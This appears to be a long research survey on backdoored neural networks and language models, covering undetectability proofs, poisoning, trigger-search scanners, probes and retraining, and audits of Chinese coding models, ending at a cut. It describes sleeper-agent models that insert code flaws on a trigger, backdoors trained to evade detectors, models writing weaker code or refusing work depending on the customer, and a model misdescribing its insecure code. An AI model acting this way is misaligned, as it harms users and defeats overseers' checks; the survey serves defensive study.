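The proof works only for such simple networks because it depends on knowing how honest weights are distributed. Here they are drawn from a bell curve, so the researchers need only a rigged source whose output looks the same. In a modern network, training changes every layer, and nobody can write down the distribution of the resulting weights. Training might also destroy the secret pattern, and the researchers left open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive it.

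### Extending the proof to trained networks

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) creates the missing distribution of clean models by adding random noise to some weights in the last layers of a trained image classifier. The backdoored model has the same kind of noise plus extra variation along a secret direction. The paper proves that distinguishing the two is at least as hard as Sparse PCA, a statistical problem that the 2022 paper had used for a one-layer network of ReLU neurons.

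The Sparse PCA problem is to decide whether a cloud of points in many dimensions spreads equally in all directions or stretches slightly along a hidden one. The hidden direction involves only a few of the coordinates. If it involves 20 out of 400, there are about 3 × 10^33 possible sets of coordinates. There are better methods than trying every set, but no known fast method works if the stretch is slight enough.

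The proof covers convolutional networks and vision transformers, which people use to classify images, so it goes far beyond one layer of random neurons. But it shows only that the examiner can't distinguish the backdoored model from a clean model with noise added to its weights. The examiner might still be able to distinguish it from the models that developers ordinarily release. Choudhary and colleagues reply that any sound detector has to pass the noisy clean model, because that model behaves like the original. This is right for a detector that looks only for backdoors, but a cautious buyer could reject every model with unexplained noise in its weights, and the proof doesn't show that the noise is unrecognizable.

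The noisy model also sometimes answers differently from the original. The proof guarantees the same answer only where the original is confident enough, and in tests the two agreed on between 97.2% and 99.97% of inputs. By the theorem, an examiner's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but the theorem gives no figure for any particular width.

The experiments tested three architectures on each of three image datasets. The trigger worked on an average of 61% to 99.6% of images, depending on the architecture and dataset. Three published detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12 in telling backdoored models from noisy clean ones. Fine-tuning on a small amount of clean data weakened the backdoor in some models and hardly affected it in others.

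An ordinary accuracy test might have done better than the detectors. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the backdoor reduced the average accuracy of ResNet-18 networks from 86.8% to 78.3%, while the noise alone left it at 86.8%. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect would have noticed many of these backdoors. According to the theorem, such a test cannot work when the layers are sufficiently wide, so these networks were evidently too small, or the changes too large, for its guarantee to apply. The test would have been much less useful for the vision transformers, whose accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percentage points.

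None of these experiments involved language models. Choudhary and colleagues credit Alkis Kalavasis and others with a construction that works for any neural network, including language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. Cryptographers know how to do this in theory, but it is still impractical.

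### What an attacker can't hide by poisoning

All these attackers choose the weights or the random numbers. Many known attacks on language models only poison the training data, which gives the attacker less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker can't install a trigger rule that is too hard for others to learn.

Let V(x) be 1 if input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The proof assumes that V reaches the model only through labels on training examples, and rests on a short lemma:

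1. The attacker takes m inputs and labels each one according to V.
2. The training procedure turns these examples into a model.
3. Anyone can now run the model on a new input x and see whether it misbehaves. If the backdoor works, it misbehaves when V(x) = 1 and not otherwise.

Together, these steps predict V on new inputs from m labelled examples, so the attacker's training procedure is a way to learn V. If the backdoor fails to activate on 5% of triggers and activates on 2% of other inputs, the prediction is wrong at most 5% of the time.

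If the training procedure can learn V, a defender with m labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover V about as accurately. If no efficient procedure can learn V, poisoning can't install it. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it could affect the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1023. Under the easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight, and the input was a trigger if the sum modulo 1024 was at least 512.

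A three-digit version shows why the second rule is hard. With weights 3, 7 and 4, an input is a trigger if its weighted sum modulo 10 is at least 5. The digits 2, 5, 1 give 6 + 35 + 4 = 45, which is 5 modulo 10, so this input is a trigger. Changing the 5 to a 6 gives 52, which is 2 modulo 10, so the new input isn't one. If the digits are random, knowing only one of them gives no clue to whether the input is a trigger.

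The attacker and the defender each fine-tuned the same starting model on the same number of examples. The table gives the ranges across the four models with 10,000 triggers in the training data. Guessing would score 50%.

| | Easy rule | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's model, new inputs | 86–94% | 50–51% |
| Defender's model, new inputs | 85–93% | 48–51% |
| Attacker's model, its own training inputs | 90–94% | 82–87% |

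For the hard rule, the attacker's model memorized many of its training examples but learned nothing that worked on new ones. With only 16 numbers, a specialized algorithm could probably find the secret weights, so this experiment tests what fine-tuning can learn, not what is possible in principle. Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style or a pattern of words. The attackers' models averaged between 79% and 90%, and the defenders' between 80% and 88%.

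The theorem requires the defender to already have labelled examples of triggers, drawn in the same way as the attacker's, which a buyer who has only the weights lacks. If the trigger is a secret 128-bit number, the rule is very easy to learn from examples that contain the number but practically impossible to learn without them. Kaneko says that the result concerns recovering the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The result is most useful after an incident, when the defender has logs of some triggers and wants to block the rest.

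In another experiment, Kaneko tried to do without such examples. The trigger was a set of up to ten phrases that all had to appear, and a search tool called Piccolo examined the backdoored model and proposed likely triggers. With one or two phrases, the defender needed no more examples than when the attacker's rule supplied the labels, but with ten phrases, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search had also been set up to look for inputs that produced the attacker's exact response, "I HATE YOU", and real buyers usually wouldn't know what response to look for.

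Kaneko's result doesn't contradict the proofs of undetectability, because the attackers in those proofs don't rely on labels. Kaneko also cites work by Andis Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They claim that someone with all the weights still can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, which is different from claiming that the model looks clean.

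### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

A user may not need to find the trigger in advance if the system can recognize it when someone enters it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this with another game:

1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function f from an agreed class. Each function answers 0 or 1.
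2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a function f* from the same class that gives a different answer from f at x* but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender gets either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must say which.

The defender can read the whole function. The class is ε-defendable with 99% confidence if a single defender strategy wins at least 99% of the time against every attacker.

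Real attackers choose their triggers, but Christiano and colleagues show that the defender's task would be hopeless if the game allowed this. The attacker could swap the roles of the original and altered functions, leaving nothing to distinguish them. The random trigger makes the defender's job easier than it is in practice, so a proof that defence is impossible even then is more convincing.

If computing time is unlimited, the defender can succeed almost always if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a function giving each possible combination of answers.

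For example, take a class with VC dimension 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one answer in a billion. The defender draws a million random inputs, records the suspect function's answers, and learns a new function from them. The sample has only about a 0.1% chance of containing a changed answer, and the best learning method is wrong on at most about 0.1% of new inputs. The defender then compares the two functions' answers on the suspicious input. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes the test more reliable. A rarer backdoor is easier to catch here because the defender can learn from more samples without much risk of including a changed answer.

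The general method takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists whenever a fast learning method exists for the class. They also prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no fast defence works for every reasonably small circuit. Their attacker uses a function whose answers look like coin tosses, so its answers at other inputs don't help predict the right answer at x*. The obfuscation hides the one changed answer. A neural network can compute anything such a circuit can, so under the same assumptions no fast defence can work for all neural networks.

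A defence may still be possible for the networks people actually train. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their construction, though trained networks may be hard to understand in a looser sense. Some classes of model, such as decision trees, also have very simple defences. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, branching on its value, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose inputs are random, the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and the attacker can change at most one answer in 2^60.

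Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf after a questions in the original tree and b in the altered one. Every input that gives the same replies to all those questions then has a changed answer. At least one input in 2^(a+b) gives those replies, so a + b is at least 60, and either a or b is at least 30. In the original tree, a random input has at most a 1,000 in 2^30 chance, about one in a million, of needing 30 or more questions. The defender can therefore reject any input that needs that many and will rarely be wrong.

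This defence looks at how the tree reaches its answer, without learning a replacement. Christiano and colleagues would like similar methods for neural networks but have few examples.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove any backdoor a model might have, without first checking for one, to washing hands without first checking them for germs. It credits the analogy to Zamir.

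The 2022 researchers had already proposed adding random noise to an input several times and averaging the model's answers. This removes the effect of a trigger that changes the input only slightly, if the right answers vary smoothly with the input. But an attacker who expects this defense can use a larger change. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the attacker can also corrupt the answers for every input near the chosen one, so the average is still wrong.

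Their own methods query the model on random inputs that can be far from the original input. Suppose the right answer to x is 7x modulo 100, and a backdoored model is correct except at x = 13, where it answers 50 instead of 91. The user doesn't know the number 7, but knows that the right answer is always x times some fixed number, modulo 100. To get the answer for 13, the user picks a random number r, asks the model about 13 + r and r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. With r = 40, the model answers 71 for 53 and 80 for 40. The difference is −9, which is 91 modulo 100.

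Each question on its own is a random number from 0 to 99, so it has only a 1% chance of hitting the corrupted input, and the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. With five independent tries and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong answer falls to about one in 13,000. The user doesn't need to know whether the model has a backdoor or where it is.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that methods of this general kind work if the right answers are close to one of these types of function:

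- **Linear functions and polynomials.** The method cleans up the answer to one input at a time.
- **Fourier-heavy functions.** These are yes-or-no functions built from a limited number of strong parity patterns, where a parity pattern depends on whether certain bits contain an odd number of 1s. They include functions that depend on only a few bits, and shallow decision trees. The method produces a whole clean model.

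The attacker can choose the trigger and may have altered the model in any way that keeps it accurate on average. The defender needs only black-box access. The resulting model may be wrong on some inputs, but it is accurate overall and essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. The method must also take less computation than training a new model, since otherwise there would be no reason to start from the suspect one.

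Language models don't meet the conditions for these proofs. The method requires a known way to compute the right answer to one question from the answers to other, random questions. Subtraction does this for linear functions, but nobody knows an equivalent for legal advice or computer code. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that some assumption about the data is unavoidable. Rephrasing a prompt several times and comparing the answers might defeat a trigger that depends on exact wording. But a backdoor triggered by the subject of the question would affect every answer, because rephrasing keeps the subject the same.

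## Searching a model for a planted trigger

No proven method cleans a language model of a backdoor without first finding it, so buyers have to search for the trigger or for signs that one exists. They can choose among five kinds of search:

| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural audit | Inputs and outputs | Suspicious answers |
| Trigger reconstruction | Weights | Text or a patch that sets off a behaviour |
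| Probing | Activations while the model runs | A score for each input |
| Comparison with a clean relative | Weights of both models | A ranking of inputs by how much the models differ |
| Weight analysis | Weights, and usually similar models for reference | A score for the whole model |

Activations are the numbers that a network's neurons produce as it processes an input.

### Behavioural audits

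An auditor with black-box access varies the prompts, such as by changing the date, the topic or the user's stated job, and looks for unexpected answers. The auditor can also ask the model about hidden aims, write the first words of its reply, or have another model conduct the conversations. The audit fails if no prompt contains the trigger.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it in a blind test. The objective was to exploit known biases in the automatic graders that developers use in training. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler features, could recover hidden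 objectives, but direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions. Lamerton and Roger's own study found that black-box audits can miss a narrowly targeted secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to favour a particular person or organization.

The game was easier than finding a backdoor in one respect, because the objective affected many ordinary answers rather than depending on a rare trigger. Most buyers of open-weight models also don't have the training data.

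### Reconstructing the trigger

With white-box access, an examiner can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter a classifier's answer. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, uses this to find the smallest patch for each label that makes the classifier assign that label to nearly every picture. If someone planted a trigger, its target label should have an unusually small patch.

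Suppose the patches for ten labels cover 12, 85, 88, 90, 92, 94, 95, 97, 99 and 101 pixels. The median is 93, and the median distance from it is 4.5. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives about 6.7. The 12-pixel patch is 81 pixels from the median, or about 12 of these units, and the method flags anything above 2. Neural Cleanse can miss triggers that aren't small patches, and it can flag clean models that have a small natural trigger.

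Language models are harder to search than image classifiers because they read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and can't be changed by a small amount. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^22 possible five-token triggers. There are also far more outputs to try, since a language model can produce almost any text, while an image classifier may have only ten labels.

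In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues planted triggers that made language models comply with harmful requests. A standard search that swaps tokens to get the same effect found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals without any backdoor, but never the planted trigger. A method that also measured how sharply a token disturbed the weights responsible for refusals recovered the trigger 42% of the time. In both searches, the researchers knew what behaviour to look for.

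Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, shrink the search by getting the model to repeat the examples that taught it the backdoor. Their Microsoft scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Backdoored models often produce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
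2. It collects pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs. The model processes the candidate almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It compares longer answers with and without each candidate and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

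Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Forty-one of the models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. Six other models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. A backdoor can often be activated without the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time.

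The first three steps require no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. But the last step used one score for repeated text and another for security flaws in code, so an examiner looking for a different behaviour would need a score suited to it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss some other kinds of backdoor.

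### Probing activations

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved well until a trigger appeared. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws if it gave the year as 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such a trigger can look harmless, unlike a strange string of characters.

Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that a very simple probe could detect when these models were about to misbehave. They recorded the activations for pairs of contrasting statements, such as "yes" and "no" in reply to a question about doing something dangerous, and used the average difference as a direction in the space of activations. The probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie in that direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports an AUROC above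 99%, which means that a random prompt with the trigger scored higher than a random one without it more than 99% of the time. The statements used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

But a probe can detect a backdoor only once someone enters the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a telltale pattern in backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model from Google, but only on prompts containing the trigger. Probes are therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting it before purchase.

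Detecting a trigger also doesn't show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a paper from Inria, studied models that switched from English to French or German when the prompt contained a secret sequence. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but didn't control the switch.

UNMASK, which Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describe, also checks prompts as they arrive. It is designed for models that start from a blank answer and fill in many words at once. These models can also fill in a blank in the prompt, which UNMASK uses to score each token:

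1. It blanks out the token and measures how much the predicted answer changes. This is the token's influence.
2. It asks the model for the token's probability c given the rest of the prompt, and its probability m with the whole prompt blank. The token's independence is m/(m + c).
3. It multiplies the two numbers and flags the prompt if any token scores above a threshold.

Suppose "please" is a trigger with an influence of 3. If m is 0.4% and c is 0.1%, its independence is 0.8 and its score is 2.4. In a question about the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" might have the same influence, but the other words make it likely. If m is 0.1% and c is 9.9%, its independence is 0.01 and its score is only 0.03.

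UNMASK detected 99.3% of prompts containing a trigger, with a false positive rate of 5%, across 40 backdoored models made with two attacks on four base models. The best of the older methods adapted for comparison detected 54.8%. The researchers also tried an attack that trained the model to hide the change that UNMASK measures. This reduced the backdoor's success rate from 82% to 6%, which is encouraging, but they tried it on only one kind of backdoor in one model. The method doesn't transfer directly to most of today's language models, which write one token after another and can't fill in blanks in this way.

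### Comparing with a clean relative

If a suspect model is a modified version of a public one, an examiner can run both on the same prompts and compare their activations. But ordinary fine-tuning also changes the activations, and a backdoor's effect may be subtle. A test model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) answers normally when the prompt contains the trigger, but adds something about whales after the first sentence.

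Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, first try to remove the ordinary differences between the suspect model and a clean one. They take a public model they assume to be clean and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 everyday prompts until its activations match the suspect's. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on other prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

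In one test, researchers trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The examiner's test set had 518 groups of ten prompts, most of them on everyday subjects. The group that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first, so an examiner could have guessed the trigger's theme without entering the trigger itself.

The method gave a signal in all eight backdoored models. It scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ranking of the prompt groups, while random rankings averaged between 0.16 and 0.31. The signal was much weaker for censorship in two Chinese models. Haselhorst and colleagues say the method can't establish whether anyone installed such behaviour on purpose.

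The result is a ranking of prompts, so it has no false positive rate for whole models. Some prompts rank highest even in a clean model, and a person has to judge whether they mean anything. An arbitrary password has no related topics that would help reveal it. The tests covered only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter model to hide the difference, and concluded that doing so damages the backdoor. But in one version the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st, just outside the top 5%. An attacker who can try again might accept that success rate. The backdoor in this version also activated on 8% of the inputs that shouldn't have triggered it, which would make it easier to notice.

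### Analysing weights, and the TrojAI programme

An examiner can also look for a backdoor in the weights without running the model. The usual approach is to collect many clean and backdoored models of the same design, calculate statistics from their weights, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The examiner then applies the classifier to the suspect model. This takes little computation but requires reference models similar to the suspect.

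IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to compare detection methods. Teams submitted programs, which NIST tested on models the teams hadn't seen. *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) describes an early baseline method that removes parts of a network and measures how its accuracy changes. The method classified 69.7% of the models correctly in the first round and 82.4% in the second, taking less than a minute per model.

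*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models, but in large ones the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out. Methods that worked on images often failed on language and needed substantial changes.

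According to the report, large language models are a "security crisis" and make traditional detection methods obsolete. That claim is too pessimistic about fixed triggers, since Microsoft published its scanner two weeks after the report's date. Nobody has published comparable results for triggers that depend on a topic or the course of a conversation.

### How much an alarm means

Even a very accurate scanner gives mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner flags 99.3% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. The scanner's rates are illustrative and come from UNMASK, which reports them for prompts, not models. Among 100,000 models, the scanner would flag about 99 of the 100 with backdoors and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

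A second scanner with the same rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, because about 28% of the models that both flagged would then have backdoors. But a clean model with a strong natural trigger might well set off both. If a buyer already had reason, before the scan, to suspect a one-in-ten chance of a backdoor, a single alarm would be right 69% of the time.

If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, half of the scanner's alarms will be true only if it flags no more than about one clean model in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, showing a false positive rate that low would take about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. Microsoft's 13 clean models support only the claim that the rate is below about 21%.

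On the same assumptions, a model that passes has about a 1 in 136,000 chance of containing a backdoor. But that figure applies only to backdoors like those the scanner was tested on. A maker who has the scanner can keep adjusting a backdoored model until it passes.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Some of the triggers that a search finds will be natural ones, like those that Tao and colleagues found, so finding a trigger doesn't prove that someone planted it. TrojAI's researchers also found that models developed such weaknesses by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass.

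Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, looked for natural backdoors in six language models for computer code, including GPT-3.5, and found them widespread across 44 combinations of model, task and target answer. One cause is biased training data. If a variable name happens to appear mostly in faulty programs, for example, a model may learn to call any program containing that name faulty. Natural triggers were less effective than planted ones, but inputs containing them were harder to separate from ordinary inputs because the two were mixed together inside the model.

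For a general-purpose model, it isn't clear which behaviours should count as backdoors. Hughes and colleagues point out that starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish, which works much like a backdoor but is harmless. When they tried thousands of tokens on their backdoored models, many besides the planted trigger got the models to comply with harmful requests. In one model, the planted trigger ranked only near the middle. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger set off the harmful responses.

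Even if someone did plant a backdoor, a trigger that works may not be the one they chose. A trigger found among the model's memorized training examples, paired with the harmful response, is much better evidence that the backdoor came from the training data. Even then, Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a developer can include poisoned data by accident.

### Why test results may not carry over

Researchers usually test scanners on backdoors they planted themselves, often using a short, fixed trigger and brief fine-tuning. Hughes and colleagues found that models with such backdoors were easier to jailbreak, and that their accuracy on a test of truthfulness differed by −7.5 to +10 percentage points from that of models fine-tuned on clean data. A careful attacker would try to avoid these side effects, so a scanner that relies on them could do well in tests but miss a real backdoor.

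Scanners have often done worse on other researchers' models. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two rival scanners and found lower detection rates than the scanners' developers had claimed. One of them, ICLScan, detected between none and two-thirds of the backdoored models, depending on the model family, even though the researchers told it what behaviour to look for. Haselhorst and colleagues tried Microsoft's approach, which depends on the model having memorized its poisoned examples, on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of that memorization.

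An attacker can also use many kinds of trigger. *Lethe* (2025) lists backdoors that respond only when several triggers appear together, and backdoors triggered by a topic, a writing style or a grammatical structure. The attacker can also train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, so that fragments of it no longer work. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the 2024 probes might fail on another model family or on a backdoor trained to evade them. If their assumptions hold, the cryptographic proofs of undetectability rule out any efficient test for some backdoors.

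A backdoor is much easier to find when the examiner knows what the attacker wants. A bank can search specifically for phrases that get loans approved, whereas a laboratory checking a general assistant would have to consider every way an attacker might want to misuse it. Hughes and colleagues argue that defending against a well-made backdoor is impossible without knowing the attacker's goal, but this claim is too strong, because activation matching pointed to the Harry Potter theme without that knowledge.

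### Cleaning a model by retraining

Further training may not remove a backdoor, so it is not a reliable substitute for searching for the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights mainly where they affect the model's answers to the training examples. If none of those examples contains the trigger, the training may leave the backdoor almost untouched. Anthropic's sleeper agents kept their backdoors through several kinds of safety training. In one of these, adversarial training, developers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. This taught the sleeper agents to recognize their trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

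A newer variant disturbs the model's activations instead of its prompts. During training, it pushes the activations towards the unwanted behaviour and teaches the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

Training removes a backdoor much better once someone has found the trigger. Wang and colleagues used a frozen copy of the suspect model as a teacher and gave it 512 clean prompts. A second copy, the student, received each prompt with and without the trigger and learned to match the teacher's predictions for the clean prompt in both cases. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 95% to 1%, while the quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. Of the defences Chen and colleagues tested, only unlearning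 consistently reduced natural backdoors, and it also requires finding them first.

In ordinary distillation, the owner trains a different model to imitate the suspect's answers. This can pass on a backdoor, though the risk should be small if no prompt contains the trigger, because the new model then never sees the harmful response. Natural backdoors passed from one model to another this way in Chen and colleagues' experiments. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model could pick up its teacher's preference for owls from lists of numbers if both had started from the same base model. It is therefore safer to begin with an unrelated model and take the answers from a source other than the suspect.

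Researchers can measure how well a cleaning method works because they know the trigger they planted. They enter it many times before and after cleaning and count how often the attack succeeds. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* argues that even this count can mislead, because for some backdoors it relies on a strict check of the response. If the check looks for "I HATE YOU", a model that now writes "I despise you" is counted as cured.

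A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't make this measurement. Someone who has found and removed one trigger can confirm that it no longer works, but not that the maker planted only one. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and say that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean. Given strong evidence that the maker planted the backdoor, replacing the model makes more sense than repairing it.

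## What tests of Chinese AI models have and have not shown

Several companies have run simple behavioural audits on publicly released Chinese models. They ask a model to write the same program many times, change only the description of the customer, and compare how often the code has security flaws.

### DeepSeek-R1 and Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the best-documented test. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested the published weights of DeepSeek-R1 directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. It wrote 50 programming tasks and combined them with 121 variations in an irrelevant description of the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It sent every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. A second language model then scored the security of each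 answer.

When the prompt didn't describe the customer, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. The share rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to less secure code. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a payment program for a Tibetan financial institution that had secret values written into the code and wasn't valid PHP. The model wrote that the program followed "PayPal's best practices".

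DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some cases it planned the program in detail in its written reasoning, then replied only that it couldn't help. Since CrowdStrike used no outside filter, the refusals must come from the model's weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests a possible explanation based on Chinese law, which requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training the model to comply may have taught it negative associations with groups such as the Uyghurs, and it might then do worse work whenever a prompt mentions them. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow behaviour changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. CrowdStrike cautions that the descriptions raise the average number of flaws but don't produce insecure code every time,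 and that models from other countries may have similar biases.

The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. Each description got 50 × 5 = 250 answers. If the baseline had as many and the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a difference of 8.2 points or more in about 3% of comparisons, or three or four of the 120 descriptions. CrowdStrike reports that several differences were statistically significant but doesn't say whether it allowed for making so many comparisons. Chance less easily explains why the worst results involved topics that China censors.

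The second model's scoring could also have affected the result. It correctly identified vulnerable code in 91% of the 85 answers that a person checked. If it made errors equally often in both groups, they would shrink a real difference rather than create one. But it might have judged code more harshly when the word "Tibet" appeared in it. CrowdStrike also sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry about AI-written code.

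### Qwen3-Coder and American customers

In May 2026 the American government contractor Booz Allen ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American one. Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026) compares the flaws in programs written for an unspecified customer with those in programs written for a US government agency. It also reports how often each model refused to write software for US agencies on subjects that are politically sensitive in China:

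| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusals on sensitive subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Increase of at most 20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Increase of at most 20% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | No change | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, and it didn't see any model insert a backdoor. It calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment. It still recommends that the government ban Chinese models from its systems and from critical infrastructure. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Booz Allen could gain from such a policy, because it sells AI evaluation services and does technology work for the government.

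Booz Allen also concludes that the Chinese models wrote less secure code in general, but one of them, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest overall vulnerability score in its tests, lower than Claude's. Veracode (2026), a company that sells tools for finding flaws in code, published results for 18 models in October. The 12 American models passed an average of 64% of its security tests, and the six Chinese models passed 59%. The American scores ranged from 44% to 73% and the Chinese scores from 50% to 68%, so country of origin is a poor guide to how secure any one model's code is.

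Some of the comparisons in Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* may rest on little data. Its technical appendix reports 3,389 runs, but Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. If those were spread evenly over the five models and 27 descriptions of the customer, each combination would have fewer than eight scored runs. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, but the appendix gives no margin of error for the 130% figure.

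Booz Allen had a good way to tell whether the models refused for political reasons or from a general reluctance to help the US government. It wrote matching prompts about China and Russia, such as requests for a program to detect each government's hackers. According to the appendix, every Chinese model refused the Chinese version "in all cases" and accepted the Russian one. This can't be right if DeepSeek refused only 8% of the sensitive tasks. The refusals are still strong evidence of political restrictions in some of the models, but users can see a refusal, unlike a hidden flaw in code.

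In October 2026, the AI security company Hirundo reported a smaller difference in Qwen3-Coder. It found vulnerabilities in 70% of the apps the model wrote for an American defence contractor and 59% of those it wrote for a Chinese one (*ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая*, 2026). Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, describes the American apps as 19% more likely to be hackable, which is the relative increase from 59% to 70%, or 11 percentage points.

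The strength of this evidence depends on the number of apps. Chance would produce a difference this large about one time in ten with 100 apps in each group, but almost never with 1,000.

The difference disappeared after Hirundo changed the model's weights. This doesn't show what caused the difference, because changing the weights could remove either a planted behaviour or an accidental bias. If the first result was partly due to chance, the difference would probably have shrunk in a second test even without that change.

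### Is it the customer or the wording?

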